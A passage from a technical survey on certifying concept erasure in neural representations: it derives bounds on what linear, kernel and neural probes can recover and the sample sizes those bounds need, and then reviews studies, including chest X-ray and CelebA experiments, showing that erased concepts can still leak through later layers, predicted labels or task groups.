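$$\min_{f \in V}\hat L(f) \;\ge\; \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N h(a_i) \;-\; C\,\left\|\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N a_i z_i \tilde x_i\right\|.$$

This inequality holds for every choice of the aᵢ, even if training has not finished. A good choice for aᵢ is the probability the trained probe assigns to the wrong label on example *i*. If the trained probe is the true minimiser, this choice makes the gap zero. The calculation takes one pass through the data. For kernel probes, the kernel's features replace x̃.

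The calculation reveals the failure of the probe that was stuck at w = 0. Every aᵢ is 1/2, and the lower bound on the loss is 0.69 − 5 × 1/2 = −1.81 nats. The duality gap is 2.5 nats, more than the concept's entropy, so the certificate is still true but rules nothing out. If training had reached w = 4.9, the gap would be 0.0007 nats.

The four points give the opposite result when the sample has equally many examples at each corner and the trained probe always outputs 1/2. The vectors aᵢzᵢx̃ᵢ then cancel, and the duality gap is exactly zero for every C. This proves, without further training, that no affine probe does better on that sample.

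### Families without a useful dual bound

The log loss of a neural network isn't a convex function of its weights, so gradient descent can stop at a probe far from the best one. Lower bounds from the dual remain valid without convexity, but Bandeira and colleagues note that the best of them can lie strictly below the true minimum. For neural probes, there is usually no known way to compute a bound close enough to the minimum to be useful.

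Log loss for a concept with discrete classes can't be negative, so zero is a valid lower bound on the sample minimum. But using it gives a certificate of about H(Z), which we already knew. Training the network from many random starting points and keeping the lowest loss makes a false certificate less likely, but it doesn't show how much lower the loss could go.

We can sometimes avoid the problem by certifying a larger family whose minimum we can compute. For instance, if every network in the family is also a kernel probe with weights of length at most C, a certificate for those kernel probes covers the networks. This bound is looser because the larger family can extract more from both the signal and the noise.

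If a network were large enough to fit arbitrary labels on the certification sample, its lowest sample loss would be close to zero whether or not the eraser had worked, so even perfect optimisation would not show whether it had.

### A certificate with an explicit optimisation term

In *Integral Probability Boundaries*, Kulynych and Asoodeh (2026) include optimisation error in a certificate for a related quantity, the largest average that a function from a family can have under a distribution P, given its average under another distribution Q. The functions take values between 0 and 1.

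This applies directly to a binary concept. Let P and Q be the distributions of representations in the two classes, and let f(x) be the probability that a probe answers "class P". The average of *f* under P is then the probe's true-positive rate, and its average under Q is its false-positive rate. An *integral probability boundary* is a curve G such that, for every probe in the family,

$$\mathbb{E}_P[f] \;\le\; G\big(\mathbb{E}_Q[f]\big).$$

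The curve limits the true-positive rate that any probe in the family can reach at each false-positive rate. A single number, such as the maximum mean discrepancy, allows the same difference between the two rates at every false-positive rate. It is therefore a loose bound when the false-positive rate is close to 0 or 1, where the two rates often cannot differ by that much.

To estimate the curve, Kulynych and Asoodeh choose a grid of non-negative weights λ. For each one, they look for the function that maximises its sample average under P minus λ times its sample average under Q. Call the value they find ĥ(λ). The certified curve is

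$$\hat G(\alpha) = \min\Big\{1,\; \min_\lambda\big[\hat h(\lambda) + \varepsilon_P + \lambda\varepsilon_Q + \varepsilon_{\text{opt}} + \lambda\alpha\big]\Big\}.$$

Here α is the average under Q, and ε_opt bounds the error in each maximisation. The terms ε_P and ε_Q account for sampling error. Each is twice the Rademacher complexity of the family plus √(ln(4/δ)/2n), where *n* is the size of the sample from P for ε_P and from Q for ε_Q. With probability at least 1 − δ, the curve is valid for every function in the family and every α.

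Kulynych and Asoodeh point out that overestimating the maximum keeps the bound valid, while underestimating it can make the bound false. They recommend the certificate only for families with tight complexity bounds and a reliable limit on optimisation error.

Their example compares 75,763 real records with the same number of synthetic ones from a generative model. Every record is a vector of non-negative numbers scaled to length 1. The functions are weighted sums of the coordinates, where the weight vector is non-negative and has length at most 1. The maximum over this family is the length of the vector obtained by subtracting λ times the mean of the Q sample from the mean of the P sample and replacing negative coordinates with zero. Because this formula is exact, the optimisation error is zero apart from rounding.

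The largest difference in averages for any function in the family was about 0.079 on the samples. At 95% confidence, the certified curve was tighter than a bound using this single number when α was at most 0.15 or at least 0.56, even though the number did not allow for sampling error. At both ends of the range, the certified difference was 0.039, about half as large.

Choosing a grid of λ values in advance could reduce the sampling terms further. For each λ on the grid, the function that is best in the population does not depend on the sample, so the earlier argument about f\* applies, and a correction for the number of grid points can replace the complexity term. With 101 values of λ, this lowers ε_P and ε_Q from about 0.013 to 0.007.

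In another experiment on the same data, Kulynych and Asoodeh use decision trees of depth three. Fitting one tree for each of ten values of λ took half a second in total on a laptop. But standard software builds these trees greedily, one split at a time, and gives no bound on how far the result is from the best tree, so those estimates come without a certificate.

If the family is not convex, the method also has a different kind of duality gap. The certified curve is the lower envelope of a set of straight lines, so it can't follow the true boundary where that boundary curves inward. This makes the bound looser, but it is still valid as long as ε_opt covers the error in each maximisation. Usually nobody can supply such an ε_opt for neural probes.

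## How large a sample do linear, kernel and neural probe families need?

The required sample size depends mostly on how large the probes' weights may be. If the weights have length at most 10, 50,000 certification examples per class are enough to limit linear and kernel probes to about 0.12 bits, using only the two class means. If the weights can be any size, standard bounds need tens of millions of examples for linear rules and billions for quadratic rules or small neural networks. Those bounds also require the best score any probe in the family reaches on the sample, which no known method computes efficiently.

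### A certificate from the class means

The following certificate combines known results. It applies to a binary concept Z with P(Z = 1) = *p* and class means μ₁ and μ₀. The family contains all logistic probes with log-odds s(x) = w·x + b, where ‖w‖ is at most B and *b* can be any number. The log loss in nats is ℓ(t) = ln(1 + e^(−t)).

As in the equal-means proof in *LEACE*, Jensen's inequality lets us replace each example with the mean of its class:

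$$L(s) \;\ge\; p\,\ell\big(s(\mu_1)\big) + (1-p)\,\ell\big(-s(\mu_0)\big).$$

The best constant predictor has log-odds ln(p/(1 − p)) and a loss of H(Z). A convex function never falls below its tangent, so we can replace both terms with their tangents at that point. The slopes are −(1 − p) for the first class and *p* for the second, and after weighting by class frequency the terms containing *b* cancel. This leaves

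$$L(s) \;\ge\; H(Z) - p(1-p)\; w\cdot(\mu_1-\mu_0).$$

The product w·(μ₁ − μ₀) is at most B times the distance between the means, so

$$I_V(X \to Z) \;\le\; p(1-p)\,B\,\|\mu_1-\mu_0\| \quad\text{nats}.$$

The same inequality limited Gaussian-kernel probes through the maximum mean discrepancy, and here it is applied to the original coordinates. The tangent is a linear loss, for which the distance between the means gives the exact best result a probe can achieve. *On integral probability metrics, φ-divergences and binary classification* (2009) proves that such distances equal the best result of a restricted classifier under a linear loss, and *PolyGraph Discrepancy* (2025) gives a short derivation for kernels.

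For a balanced concept, we can get a slightly tighter limit without using the tangent line. If D is the distance between the means, the usable information is at most ln 2 − ln(1 + e^(−BD/2)), which never exceeds one bit.

Jensen's inequality does not account for the spread within each class, so the certificate can be loose. Suppose the spread is the same in every direction and the remaining signal is weak. If B equals the length that the best probe needs, the certificate is about twice the usable information. Increasing B beyond that length raises the certificate without raising the usable information.

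### How accurately a sample determines a mean

We only have sample means, so the certificate needs a margin for their error. Suppose every vector has length at most 1 and a class has *n* independent examples. The mean squared error of its sample mean is at most 1/n, so the expected error is at most 1/√n. Replacing one example moves the sample mean by at most 2/n. McDiarmid's inequality, which *MONK* (2018) states in the form needed here, then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

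$$\|\hat\mu-\mu\| \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)}}{\sqrt n}.$$

For 95% confidence overall, we allow each class a 2.5% chance of failure. With 50,000 examples per class, each sample mean is then within 0.0166 of the true one. If the two sample means coincide, the population means are at most 0.033 apart. For *p* = 1/2 and B = 10, the certificate is

$$\tfrac14 \times 10 \times 0.0332 = 0.083 \text{ nats} = 0.12 \text{ bits}.$$

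For B = 1 it is 0.012 bits. A leak of 0.12 bits is not small, because a probe gains that much if it gives its answer a probability of 70% every time and is right 70% of the time. The corresponding accuracy for 0.012 bits is 56%.

Even when two classes have the same population mean, their sample means usually differ. The expected distance between the sample means is then at most 0.0063, which would add at most 0.02 bits on average for B = 10. Applying McDiarmid's inequality once to the difference between the means, instead of separately to each class, lowers the original 0.12 bits to 0.08.

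The same 100,000 examples can be used both to fit the eraser and to certify it. Suppose the eraser is an orthogonal projection that removes the difference between the sample means. The sample means are then equal after erasure. A projection never lengthens a vector, so the population means after erasure are no further apart than the estimation error, which is at most 0.033, and the 0.12-bit certificate still holds. LEACE can lengthen vectors, so its certificate has to be multiplied by the largest factor by which its matrix stretches any vector.

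The number of coordinates does not appear in the margin. Bounding each of the 768 coordinates separately and combining the results would have given a certificate of 2.9 nats for B = 10, more than four times the concept's entropy. *Empirical Bernstein in smooth Banach spaces* (2024) points out that combining bounds for separate directions is useless when there are infinitely many directions.

The margin is smaller when the vectors have low variance. *An Empirical Bernstein Inequality for Dependent Data in Hilbert Spaces and Applications* (2025) proves a bound for independent vectors in which the main term depends on their mean squared distance from the mean. If we know only that the vectors have length at most 1, the margin is again 0.12 bits. If we also know that their mean squared distance from the class mean is at most 0.1, the margin falls to 0.04 bits.

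For a rare concept, the certificate is smaller in bits but larger as a share of the entropy. If 1,000 of the 100,000 examples are positive and *p* is 1%, the certificate for B = 10 is 0.018 bits, which is 23% of the concept's entropy, compared with 12% in the balanced case.

The one-sided bound from the previous section gives a similar margin here. With these weights, the best probe's log-odds lie between −20 and 20, so Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.11 bits on the same 100,000 examples. To use this bound, we must also train a probe and bound its duality gap, but the bound accounts for the spread within classes. It is the better choice when large weights are allowed but the real probes gain little from them.

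### What the weight limit excludes

Suppose one coordinate of X is 0.001 when Z = 1 and −0.001 when Z = 0, and the other coordinates are noise unrelated to Z. The class means are 0.002 apart, far less than the sampling error of 0.033. A probe with weights of length 10 can gain only 0.007 bits, but with a weight of 5,000 on that coordinate, a probe has log-odds of 5 or −5 and gains 0.99 bits. The certificate for B = 10 is correct, but it doesn't rule out recovering the concept almost perfectly with larger weights. Sharma and Khattar's rounding errors left this kind of trace of the concept.

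Without a limit on the probe's weights, no sample is large enough for a comparison of class means to rule out recovery, because a signal that predicts the concept perfectly can be smaller than any given sampling error.

The certificate also has to state the scale of the vectors along with the limit B. If we multiply every vector by ten, a probe can make the same predictions with weights one tenth as long. The certificate therefore depends on B times the maximum length of a vector, so a few very long vectors weaken it for all of them. Whoever releases the vectors can shorten the outliers first, but the certificate then covers only the shortened versions.

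A limit of 10 may be strict even for vectors of length 1. If such vectors have 768 coordinates and point in all directions equally often, each coordinate has a standard deviation of only 0.036. The table shows how much a probe's log-odds can then vary, and what 50,000 examples per class can certify when the sample means coincide.

| Weight limit B | Largest standard deviation of the log-odds | Certificate | Tighter certificate for balanced classes |
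|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.012 bits | 0.012 bits |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.12 bits | 0.11 bits |
| 28 | 1.0 | 0.34 bits | 0.30 bits |
| 83 | 3.0 | 1.0 bits | 0.68 bits |

A typical prediction from a probe with B = 10 is only about 59% confident. More confident probes need longer weights, and the B needed for a given confidence grows with the square root of the number of coordinates. The sample size for a given certificate grows with B², so in this example it grows in proportion to the number of coordinates. B usually depends on the number of coordinates, even though the sample-size formula doesn't include it. Real representations often vary much more in some directions than in others, and a probe that uses the high-variance directions can reach the same confidence with shorter weights.

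### Bounded kernels

The proof used only lengths and inner products, so it also works for kernel features, even if there are infinitely many. Gaussian-kernel feature vectors always have length 1. With 50,000 examples per class and a sample mean difference of zero in feature space, the certificates are again 0.12 bits for B = 10 and 0.012 bits for B = 1.

We have to choose the kernel before looking at the sample. To cover 100 values of γ at once, we can divide the 5% chance of failure among them, which raises the certificate for B = 10 only to 0.16 bits. *A Uniform Concentration Inequality for Kernel-Based Two-Sample Statistics* (2024) proves bounds that hold for a set of functions at once, so we do not always need a list of γ values.

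A better estimate of the means would not change the rate. Tolstikhin and Sriperumbudur (2016), in *Minimax Estimation of Kernel Mean Embeddings*, proved that for continuous kernels that depend only on x − y, no estimator of a kernel mean has a worst-case error that shrinks faster than 1/√n. This holds even if the data have a very smooth density. Reducing 0.12 bits to 0.012 bits this way at B = 10 would take 100 times as much data, or 5 million examples per class. The theorem applies to estimates of means, so other certificates could improve faster.

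### Linear rules of any size

The accuracy of a threshold rule does not depend on the size of its weights, because doubling *w* and *b* changes none of its answers. A bound on accuracy can therefore cover all linear rules, however large their weights. It would also detect the coordinate with values of ±0.001, since a threshold at zero classifies every example correctly.

The classical bound uses the *Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension*, the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. For linear rules on d coordinates it is d + 1, so with 768 coordinates it is 769. In the plane, a line can separate any labelling of three corners of a square, but every set of four points has some labelling that no line can separate.

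Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory*, give the bound in two parts. Let Π(m) be the largest number of different labellings that the rules can produce on *m* points. With probability at least 1 − δ, the sample accuracy of every rule is within

$$\sqrt{\frac{8\ln\big(4\,\Pi(2N)/\delta\big)}{N}}$$

of its population accuracy. If the VC dimension is *v* and *m* is larger than *v*, then Π(m) is at most (em/v)^v. The number of labellings therefore grows only as a power of the sample size, while the number of conceivable labellings doubles with each new point.

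With 100,000 examples, 768 coordinates and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.64. For a balanced concept, accuracy can exceed chance by at most 0.5, so the bound doesn't rule out any level of accuracy. The margin falls below 0.5 at about 175,000 examples and reaches 0.05, or five percentage points, at about 30 million.

A certificate can use a much smaller margin. The linear rule that is most accurate in the population does not depend on the sample, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to it. With 100,000 examples and 95% confidence, its population accuracy is at most 0.4 percentage points above the best accuracy any linear rule reaches on the sample. Noise still inflates that best sample accuracy. If the labels are coin flips and the vectors are Gaussian, a rule that uses the difference between the sample means as its weights correctly classifies about 53.5% of that sample. The best rule does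 at least as well, so the certified upper bound on accuracy would typically be at least 54%, even after perfect erasure.

Computing the best sample accuracy is the harder problem. Ben-David and colleagues noted that it is NP-hard in general. If we instead use the accuracy of a rule found by logistic regression, the certificate could be false. Log loss avoids this problem because it is convex, but it requires a weight limit.

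### Quadratic rules and neural networks

With 768 coordinates, a quadratic probe has 296,064 features, excluding the constant. A threshold rule on these features has a VC dimension of 296,065, and the VC bound is uninformative for a balanced concept below about 67 million examples. Reducing the bound's margin to five percentage points takes about 12 billion examples.

The mean-difference certificate gives a very different number for the same features. The kernel (x·y + 1)²/4 includes all the quadratic features and satisfies k(x, x) ≤ 1 for vectors of length at most 1, so 100,000 examples again give 0.12 bits with a weight limit of B = 10. But if the vectors point in all directions equally often, the product of two coordinates is typically about 1/768. For log-odds that depend on one such product to have a standard deviation of 1, the weights must have length about 1,090. Certifying 0.12 bits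 with that limit would take almost 600 million examples per class. So both counting features and limiting weights require very large samples to cover quadratic probes that respond strongly to a single product.

A neural probe can have fewer parameters than a quadratic one. A network with 768 inputs and one hidden layer of 256 units has 196,608 weights in its first layer, and 197,121 parameters in total. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues describe a crude way to handle such a family. If a computer stores *k* parameters as 64-bit numbers, the family has at most 2^(64k) members. For a finite family of size M, the margin on accuracy is at most

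$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2M/\delta)}{N}}.$$

For this network, the margin falls below 0.5 at 70 million examples and reaches 0.05 at 7 billion.

Such bounds are loose because they cover every setting of the weights and every possible data distribution. Training on ordinary data reaches only a small part of the family, and the networks it finds often predict new data much better than the bounds guarantee. But an auditor cannot ignore the other settings, because an attacker might find one of them.

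Bounds that limit the weights are more promising. Consider networks of the form

$$s(x) = b + \sum_j a_j \max(0,\, u_j\cdot x), \qquad \sum_j |a_j|\,\|u_j\| \le B.$$

The tangent argument works for any score, so the usable information is at most p(1 − p) times the largest difference a probe can produce between the two classes' average scores. For these networks, that difference is at most B times the largest difference that a single hidden unit with weights of length 1 can produce, so the bound does not depend on the number of hidden units. Standard Rademacher bounds give a sampling margin of about 0.11 bits for B = 10 with 50,000 examples per class, the same as for linear probes.

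To use the margin, we have to find the single hidden unit that best separates the classes on the sample. This is a non-convex search over 768 weights, and no known efficient method is guaranteed to find the best unit.

Ordinary networks also exceed the limit. Suppose each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1, so that vectors have a length of about 28. With a common default random initialization, the sum above is about 4.6 before training. Rescaling the vectors to length 1 makes this equivalent to B = 128, which gives a margin of 1.4 bits. For deeper networks, researchers have derived bounds from various norms of the weights, but Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues consider these still too loose to explain why trained networks generalize as well as they do.

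### Fitting random labels

We can estimate a family's complexity on the actual vectors instead of assuming the worst case. We replace the concept labels with coin flips, train the probes on them and record the accuracy on the same examples. When the loss counts errors, the Rademacher complexity equals the expected accuracy of the best rule on these random labels, minus one half. The complexity is therefore small if the family never does much better than 50%, and one half if it always reaches 100%. In the latter case, bounds that add twice the complexity cannot rule out any error rate.

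For linear probes whose weight vectors have length at most B, we can calculate the largest correlation that any probe in the family can have with a set of random signs without training. It is B times the length of the average vector, after each vector has been multiplied by its random sign. With 100,000 vectors of length at most 1 and B = 10, the expected value of this largest correlation is at most 0.032.

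Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues conclude that Rademacher bounds for neural networks will probably be trivial, because networks have fitted random labels perfectly in experiments.

A low score on random labels is harder to interpret, because the complexity depends on the best probe in the family, which training may not find. If a trained network reaches only 52% on random labels, the family's complexity is at least 0.02 but could be much higher. The test therefore has the same weakness as an ordinary probe. It can show that a family is too rich for a useful bound, but not that the family is simple.

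Counting bits gives a limit in the other direction. *Reasoning as State Transition* (2026) argues that a probe's parameters can hold only so much information about a set of labels. Let the labels be N independent coin flips, and let the parameters hold at most P bits. The predictions can then carry at most P bits about the labels. If the probe is right on a share *a* of the examples and h₂ is the entropy of a coin in bits, Fano's inequality leads to

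$$1 - h_2(a) \;\le\; P/N.$$

When the number of examples N is much larger than the number of parameters P, a probe's accuracy on random labels has to be close to 50%, however well it is trained. At 32 bits per parameter, a linear probe with 769 parameters holds at most 24,608 bits, so it cannot average more than 55% on random labels once there are about 3.4 million examples. The 256-unit network holds up to 6.3 million bits, so the same limit applies only from about 870 million examples. With 100,000 examples, counting bits does not rule out a perfect fit by the network.

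### When network probes fail but a kernel probe succeeds

Since no useful bound is available for most neural probes, auditors train a few networks and report the best result. Akbari and colleagues show that this can be misleading. To measure leakage after each erasure, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 128 units from three random starting points, and a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel under seven settings. They reported the highest accuracy of the ten runs.

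One test replaced the usual series of small erasure steps with a single encoder with four hidden layers. The network probes then scored at chance, which looked like complete erasure. But a support vector machine still recovered the concept with about 80% accuracy. It used a narrow kernel and a heavy penalty on training errors, which let its boundary follow the data closely.

Akbari and colleagues then reduced the number of dimensions with the kernel step of their own method and retrained the networks, which now did about as well as the support vector machine. They conclude that the concept had been present all along and that the networks had failed because they were hard to train. The kernel step also computes new nonlinear features, so the second result does not prove that the original networks could have recovered the concept from the original vectors. But the 80% does show that the concept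 was still there.

Akbari and colleagues also propose checking accuracy on the training data. If a flexible probe cannot fit even the examples it was trained on, they take this as stronger evidence that the classes overlap. After they applied their full method, the training accuracy of a network with five hidden layers fell to near chance. But large networks can fit even random labels, so this result may instead mean that training stopped too early. They also note that, in a finite sample with many dimensions, the classes are unlikely to overlap so closely that no classifier could fit them.

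### The families compared

A guarantee against every classifier needs far less data if the representation is simple, as in the decision-tree method of Jovanović and colleagues. If each input falls into one of 100 cells, a classifier for a binary concept assigns one of two answers to each cell, so there are 2^100 possible classifiers. The bound for finite families then gives a margin of 3.8 points with 100,000 examples. The best classifier on the sample picks the more common answer in each cell.

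The table assumes a balanced concept, 95% confidence and, except in the last row, vectors with 768 coordinates. Margins for usable information are in bits, and margins for accuracy are in points. The accuracy margins hold for all rules in a family at once.

| Family | Assumptions | Margin with 100,000 examples | Examples for 0.012 bits or 5 points | What we have to compute on the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
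| Linear logistic probes | Vectors of length at most 1, B = 10 | 0.12 bits | 10 million | Two class means |
| Kernel logistic probes | k(x, x) at most 1, B = 10, kernel fixed in advance | 0.12 bits | 10 million | Average similarities between pairs of examples |
| Networks with one hidden layer and limited weights | Vectors of length at most 1, B = 10 | 0.11 bits | 9 million | The best single hidden unit, with no known efficient method |
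| Linear threshold rules | None on the weights | 64 points (vacuous) | 30 million | The fewest errors, NP-hard in general |
| Quadratic threshold rules | None on the weights | Vacuous | 12 billion | The fewest errors, with no known efficient method |
| Networks with 256 hidden units | 64-bit parameters | Vacuous | 7 billion | The fewest errors, with no known efficient method |
| All classifiers on 100 cells | Each input reduced to its cell | 3.8 points | 58,000 | The more common class in each cell |

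## What can a certified representation still reveal?

A function outside the certified family can still recover the concept from a certified representation. That function could be an attacker's neural network or the next layer of the same model. Computation can increase usable information, as decryption did in the example from Xu and colleagues. Useful neural networks do something similar when they compute features from a photograph, because a linear classifier can do much more with those features than with the pixels.

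A certificate for X does extend to a transformed copy when the transformation followed by any probe in the family is also in the family. An affine layer followed by an affine probe is still affine, so a certificate for affine probes holds after another affine layer. It does not hold after the nonlinear functions that networks apply between such layers. The most common one, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. With the four points in the plane, two ReLU units are enough to recover the concept, because max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, −x₁ − x₂) is 2 when Z = +1 and 0 when Z = −1.

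### Later layers can bring the concept back

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) used INLP to remove linguistic properties from one layer of BERT, then trained probes on all the later layers. One experiment removed coarse part of speech from one of the first seven layers, with no input words masked. Probes on later layers were only 5.7 to 12.7 percentage points less accurate than on the unedited model.

INLP can leave some linear information behind, so that experiment does not show how much the later layers restored. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) gives a cleaner test because it uses LEACE. The target was Δm_r, a number related to brightness. Before erasure, a linear probe on the output of the model's first block explained 90% of its variance on held-out data. After erasure, a newly fitted probe explained none. But after the attention step of the next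 block, a probe explained 90.9%, compared with 91.2% in the unedited model.

According to the paper, the model may have recomputed the erased representation or formed a different one. Either way, the certificate for the first block stopped holding within one block, which is why concept scrubbing erases the concept again at every layer.

### Predicted labels can reveal a guarded concept

Suppose we erase gender from a representation and train a linear classifier on it to predict sentiment. Ravfogel and colleagues asked whether the predicted labels could reveal gender, and the answer depends on how many labels the classifier has.

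With two labels, the predictions provably reveal no more than the certificate allows, but only for an unusual family of probes. A *discretized log-linear* probe computes an affine score and outputs a probability of either δ or 1 − δ, depending on the score's sign. If the usable information in the representation is below ε for this family, the usable information in the predicted label Ŷ is also below ε.

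The proof uses the condition for extending a certificate to a transformed copy. A discretized probe applied to a binary label can only output the label, its opposite or a constant. Each of these is a single threshold on the original representation, so the family already contains all three.

The restriction to two probabilities matters because it ties usable information to accuracy. For δ above one half, a short calculation shows that a discretized probe's usable information is its gain in accuracy over the best constant, multiplied by log₂(δ/(1 − δ)). The theorem therefore requires a guarantee about accuracy, which LEACE does not give. In the earlier example where X is 0, 1 or −2, the concept is linearly guarded and logistic probes gain nothing, but the labels from the rule "X above 0.5" carry 0.46 bits about the concept.

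With more labels, the theorem fails even for ordinary probes related to the discretized family. A linear output layer's scores are linear in the representation, but choosing the label with the highest score is a nonlinear step. Earlier work had argued from the linearity of the scores that such a layer cannot recover an erased concept, but that argument does not cover the choice of label.

Ravfogel and colleagues demonstrate this with a cluster of points in each quadrant of the plane, where opposite quadrants share a concept value. Give a four-label classifier these weight vectors:

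$$\alpha(1,1), \quad \alpha(-1,1), \quad \alpha(-1,-1), \quad \alpha(1,-1).$$

For any positive α, the highest score identifies the quadrant. A second linear model takes the predicted label as input and recovers the concept completely. It gives the first and third labels one weight and the other two the opposite weight, and larger weights bring the usable information as close to one bit as we like. The construction also works for any arrangement of flat boundaries in which all points in the same region have the same concept value.

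They also tested the theory on biographies represented by BERT vectors. After they erased gender with R-LACE, linear probes predicted it at most 2% better than always guessing the more common gender. They then trained two kinds of classifier on the erased vectors. The first predicted professions. They trained the second, adversarial kind jointly with a gender predictor that took its labels as input, so those labels didn't have to mean anything.

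For 15 random pairs of professions, the ordinary two-label classifiers leaked very little information about gender. The adversarial ones leaked more, though less than a probe could extract from the unedited vectors. In tests of adversarial classifiers with 2 to 64 labels, four to eight labels were enough to recover almost all the gender information.

An ordinary classifier with eight professions would not necessarily leak as much. An adversarial classifier and its gender predictor together amount to a small neural network, which the linear certificate does not cover. But each part is linear, so someone who checked only that every model in a pipeline was linear would miss the leak.

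### Why erasure overall leaves leakage within groups

People who receive a representation often know something else about each example, such as its task label. In the hospital example, the task is to detect a collapsed lung and the concept is whether the patient had a chest tube. Tubes are a treatment for collapsed lungs, so the diagnosis alone is strong evidence of whether the patient had one. He and colleagues call inferring the concept from the task label *imputation*. They separate it from *conditional leakage*, which is whatever the vectors reveal about the tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

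Let Y be 1 for a collapsed lung and 0 otherwise, and let q = P(Y = 1). For each diagnosis *y*, let μ_y be the mean vector, ρ_y the share of patients with a tube, and c_y the covariance between X and Z within that group. The law of total covariance says that the overall covariance is the average covariance within groups plus the covariance between the group averages:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X,Z) = (1-q)\,c_0 + q\,c_1 + q(1-q)(\rho_1-\rho_0)(\mu_1-\mu_0).$$

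If the concept is linearly guarded overall, the left-hand side is zero. If it is also guarded within each diagnosis, c₀ and c₁ are zero, so the last term must be zero too. Then either tubes are equally common in both groups (ρ₁ = ρ₀), or the two diagnoses have the same mean vector (μ₁ = μ₀) and no linear probe can use the vectors to detect a collapsed lung. So when the task and the concept are associated, an eraser cannot guard the concept both overall and within each task group while keeping a linear signal about the task.

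The hospital data show what overall guarding does to a diagnostic score. About 88% of patients with a tube had a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. Suppose a collapsed lung raises the average score by 1 whether or not there is a tube. To make the overall averages equal, erasure has to lower the score of patients with a tube by 0.88 − 0.11 = 0.77:

| Average score after erasure | No tube | Tube |
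|---|---|---|
| No collapsed lung | 0 | −0.77 |
| Collapsed lung | 1 | 0.23 |
| All patients | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The overall averages match, but anyone who knows the diagnosis can use the difference of 0.77 between the columns. The score also works less well, because the difference between a patient with a treated collapsed lung and a patient with neither condition has fallen from 1 to 0.23.

Even when the edited vectors X are fully independent of the concept Z, they can reveal Z when combined with the task label Y. He and colleagues prove that if Y and Z are associated and X still carries information about Y, then X must depend on Z within at least one task group. Leakage is also possible without an association. If Y and Z are independent fair coin flips and X records only whether they match, X alone carries no information about Z, but X and Y together determine it.

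### Erasing the concept within each task group

Task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), the variant mentioned earlier that equalizes the means within each diagnosis, sets c₀ and c₁ to zero and leaves the last term of the equation alone. He and colleagues apply the LEACE formula to a concept with two coordinates, one for each diagnosis. The coordinate for diagnosis *y* is Z − ρ_y for patients with that diagnosis and zero for everyone else.

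The result is one affine map that removes at most two directions. Fitting it requires both labels for every example, but applying it to new vectors requires neither. It makes the smallest mean squared edit of any affine eraser that meets the two conditions. In exchange, it gives up linear guardedness overall, since the covariance with the concept becomes

$$\mathrm{Cov}(r(X),Z) = (\rho_1-\rho_0)\,\mathrm{Cov}(r(X),Y).$$

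He and colleagues tested both erasers on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. Of these, 3,196 showed a collapsed lung, 1,423 showed a tube and 1,253 showed both. They trained logistic regression and a network with two hidden layers as attackers and chose between them on validation data. For attackers given the diagnosis, they measured the AUROC within each diagnosis group and averaged the results. The table gives AUROCs for vectors from a model trained on chest X-rays.

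| | No edit | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, attacker sees only the vectors | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, within diagnosis groups | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, within groups, logistic attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Collapsed lung, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, network probe | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

After LEACE, an attacker could still predict tubes within diagnosis groups with an AUROC of 0.771, so the vectors revealed more than the diagnosis does. An auditor who looked only at overall scores might conclude otherwise, because the attacker without the diagnosis scored 0.804, while guessing from the diagnosis alone gives 0.886. The same comparison would make TC-LEACE look leakier than LEACE, although the two leaked about equally within groups.

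TC-LEACE mainly helped by keeping the representation useful. LEACE lowered the linear probe's AUROC for collapsed lungs by 0.176, compared with only 0.042 for TC-LEACE. Network probes lost little performance with either eraser, which suggests that LEACE made the diagnosis harder for linear probes to detect but did not remove it.

On new patients, TC-LEACE did not reduce leakage within groups, partly because of the sampling error described earlier. When the researchers fitted the erasers on the released vectors, a network attacker's AUROC within groups was 0.740 after LEACE and 0.655 after TC-LEACE. Sampling error does not explain all of the leakage, because a logistic attacker still reached AUROCs of 0.564 and 0.530 in the two groups after LEACE, even though the overall guarantee was exact for these vectors.

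Another method subtracts from each vector its best linear prediction given the concept label, as the oracle version of LEACE does. This edit raised a network attacker's AUROC within groups from 0.877 to 0.944. Like QLEACE, it depends on each vector's label, so it can add information.

### How much the association matters

The X-rays provide only one pair of labels, with an unusually strong association. To vary the strength of the association, He and colleagues used the CelebA photographs. They chose 100 pairs of attributes in advance, treating one attribute in each pair as the task and the other as the concept. They kept the 85 pairs that had at least 100 test photographs for every combination of the two labels in every fold. The difference between the task label's frequency with the concept and its frequency without it ranged from 0 to 0.68.

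After LEACE, linear attackers without the task label averaged at most 0.554, but network attackers averaged between 0.863 and 0.903 across the four image models. Within task groups, the best attackers averaged between 0.860 and 0.900 and kept at least 91.5% of their original advantage over chance. Most of this leakage is nonlinear. For vectors from the image model CLIP, a logistic attacker given the task label averaged only 0.579, and 0.619 for the most strongly associated third of pairs.

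For those strongly associated pairs, TC-LEACE removed about two thirds of the linear probes' loss from comparing photographs that differed in the concept. For the most weakly associated third, it did slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it removes an extra direction. The average improvement over all 85 pairs was not significant in the planned test after correction for multiple comparisons. The case for TC-LEACE is therefore good only when the association is strong.

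Before editing anything, an organisation can estimate how much performance it would lose through overall erasure. A formula derived by He and colleagues uses the strength of the association and the accuracy of a linear probe within each concept group. For LEACE on CelebA, it predicted the AUROC lost in comparisons between concept groups with an average error of about 0.003.

Pont and Garth found leakage within task groups in four other datasets. After erasure, they trained a separate linear probe for each task class and a neural network on all the data. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of a probe's accuracy on the two concept classes. Chance is 50%.

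| Task and concept | Linear, within task classes, no edit | Linear, within task classes, LEACE | Network, LEACE | Task accuracy, no edit | Task accuracy, LEACE |
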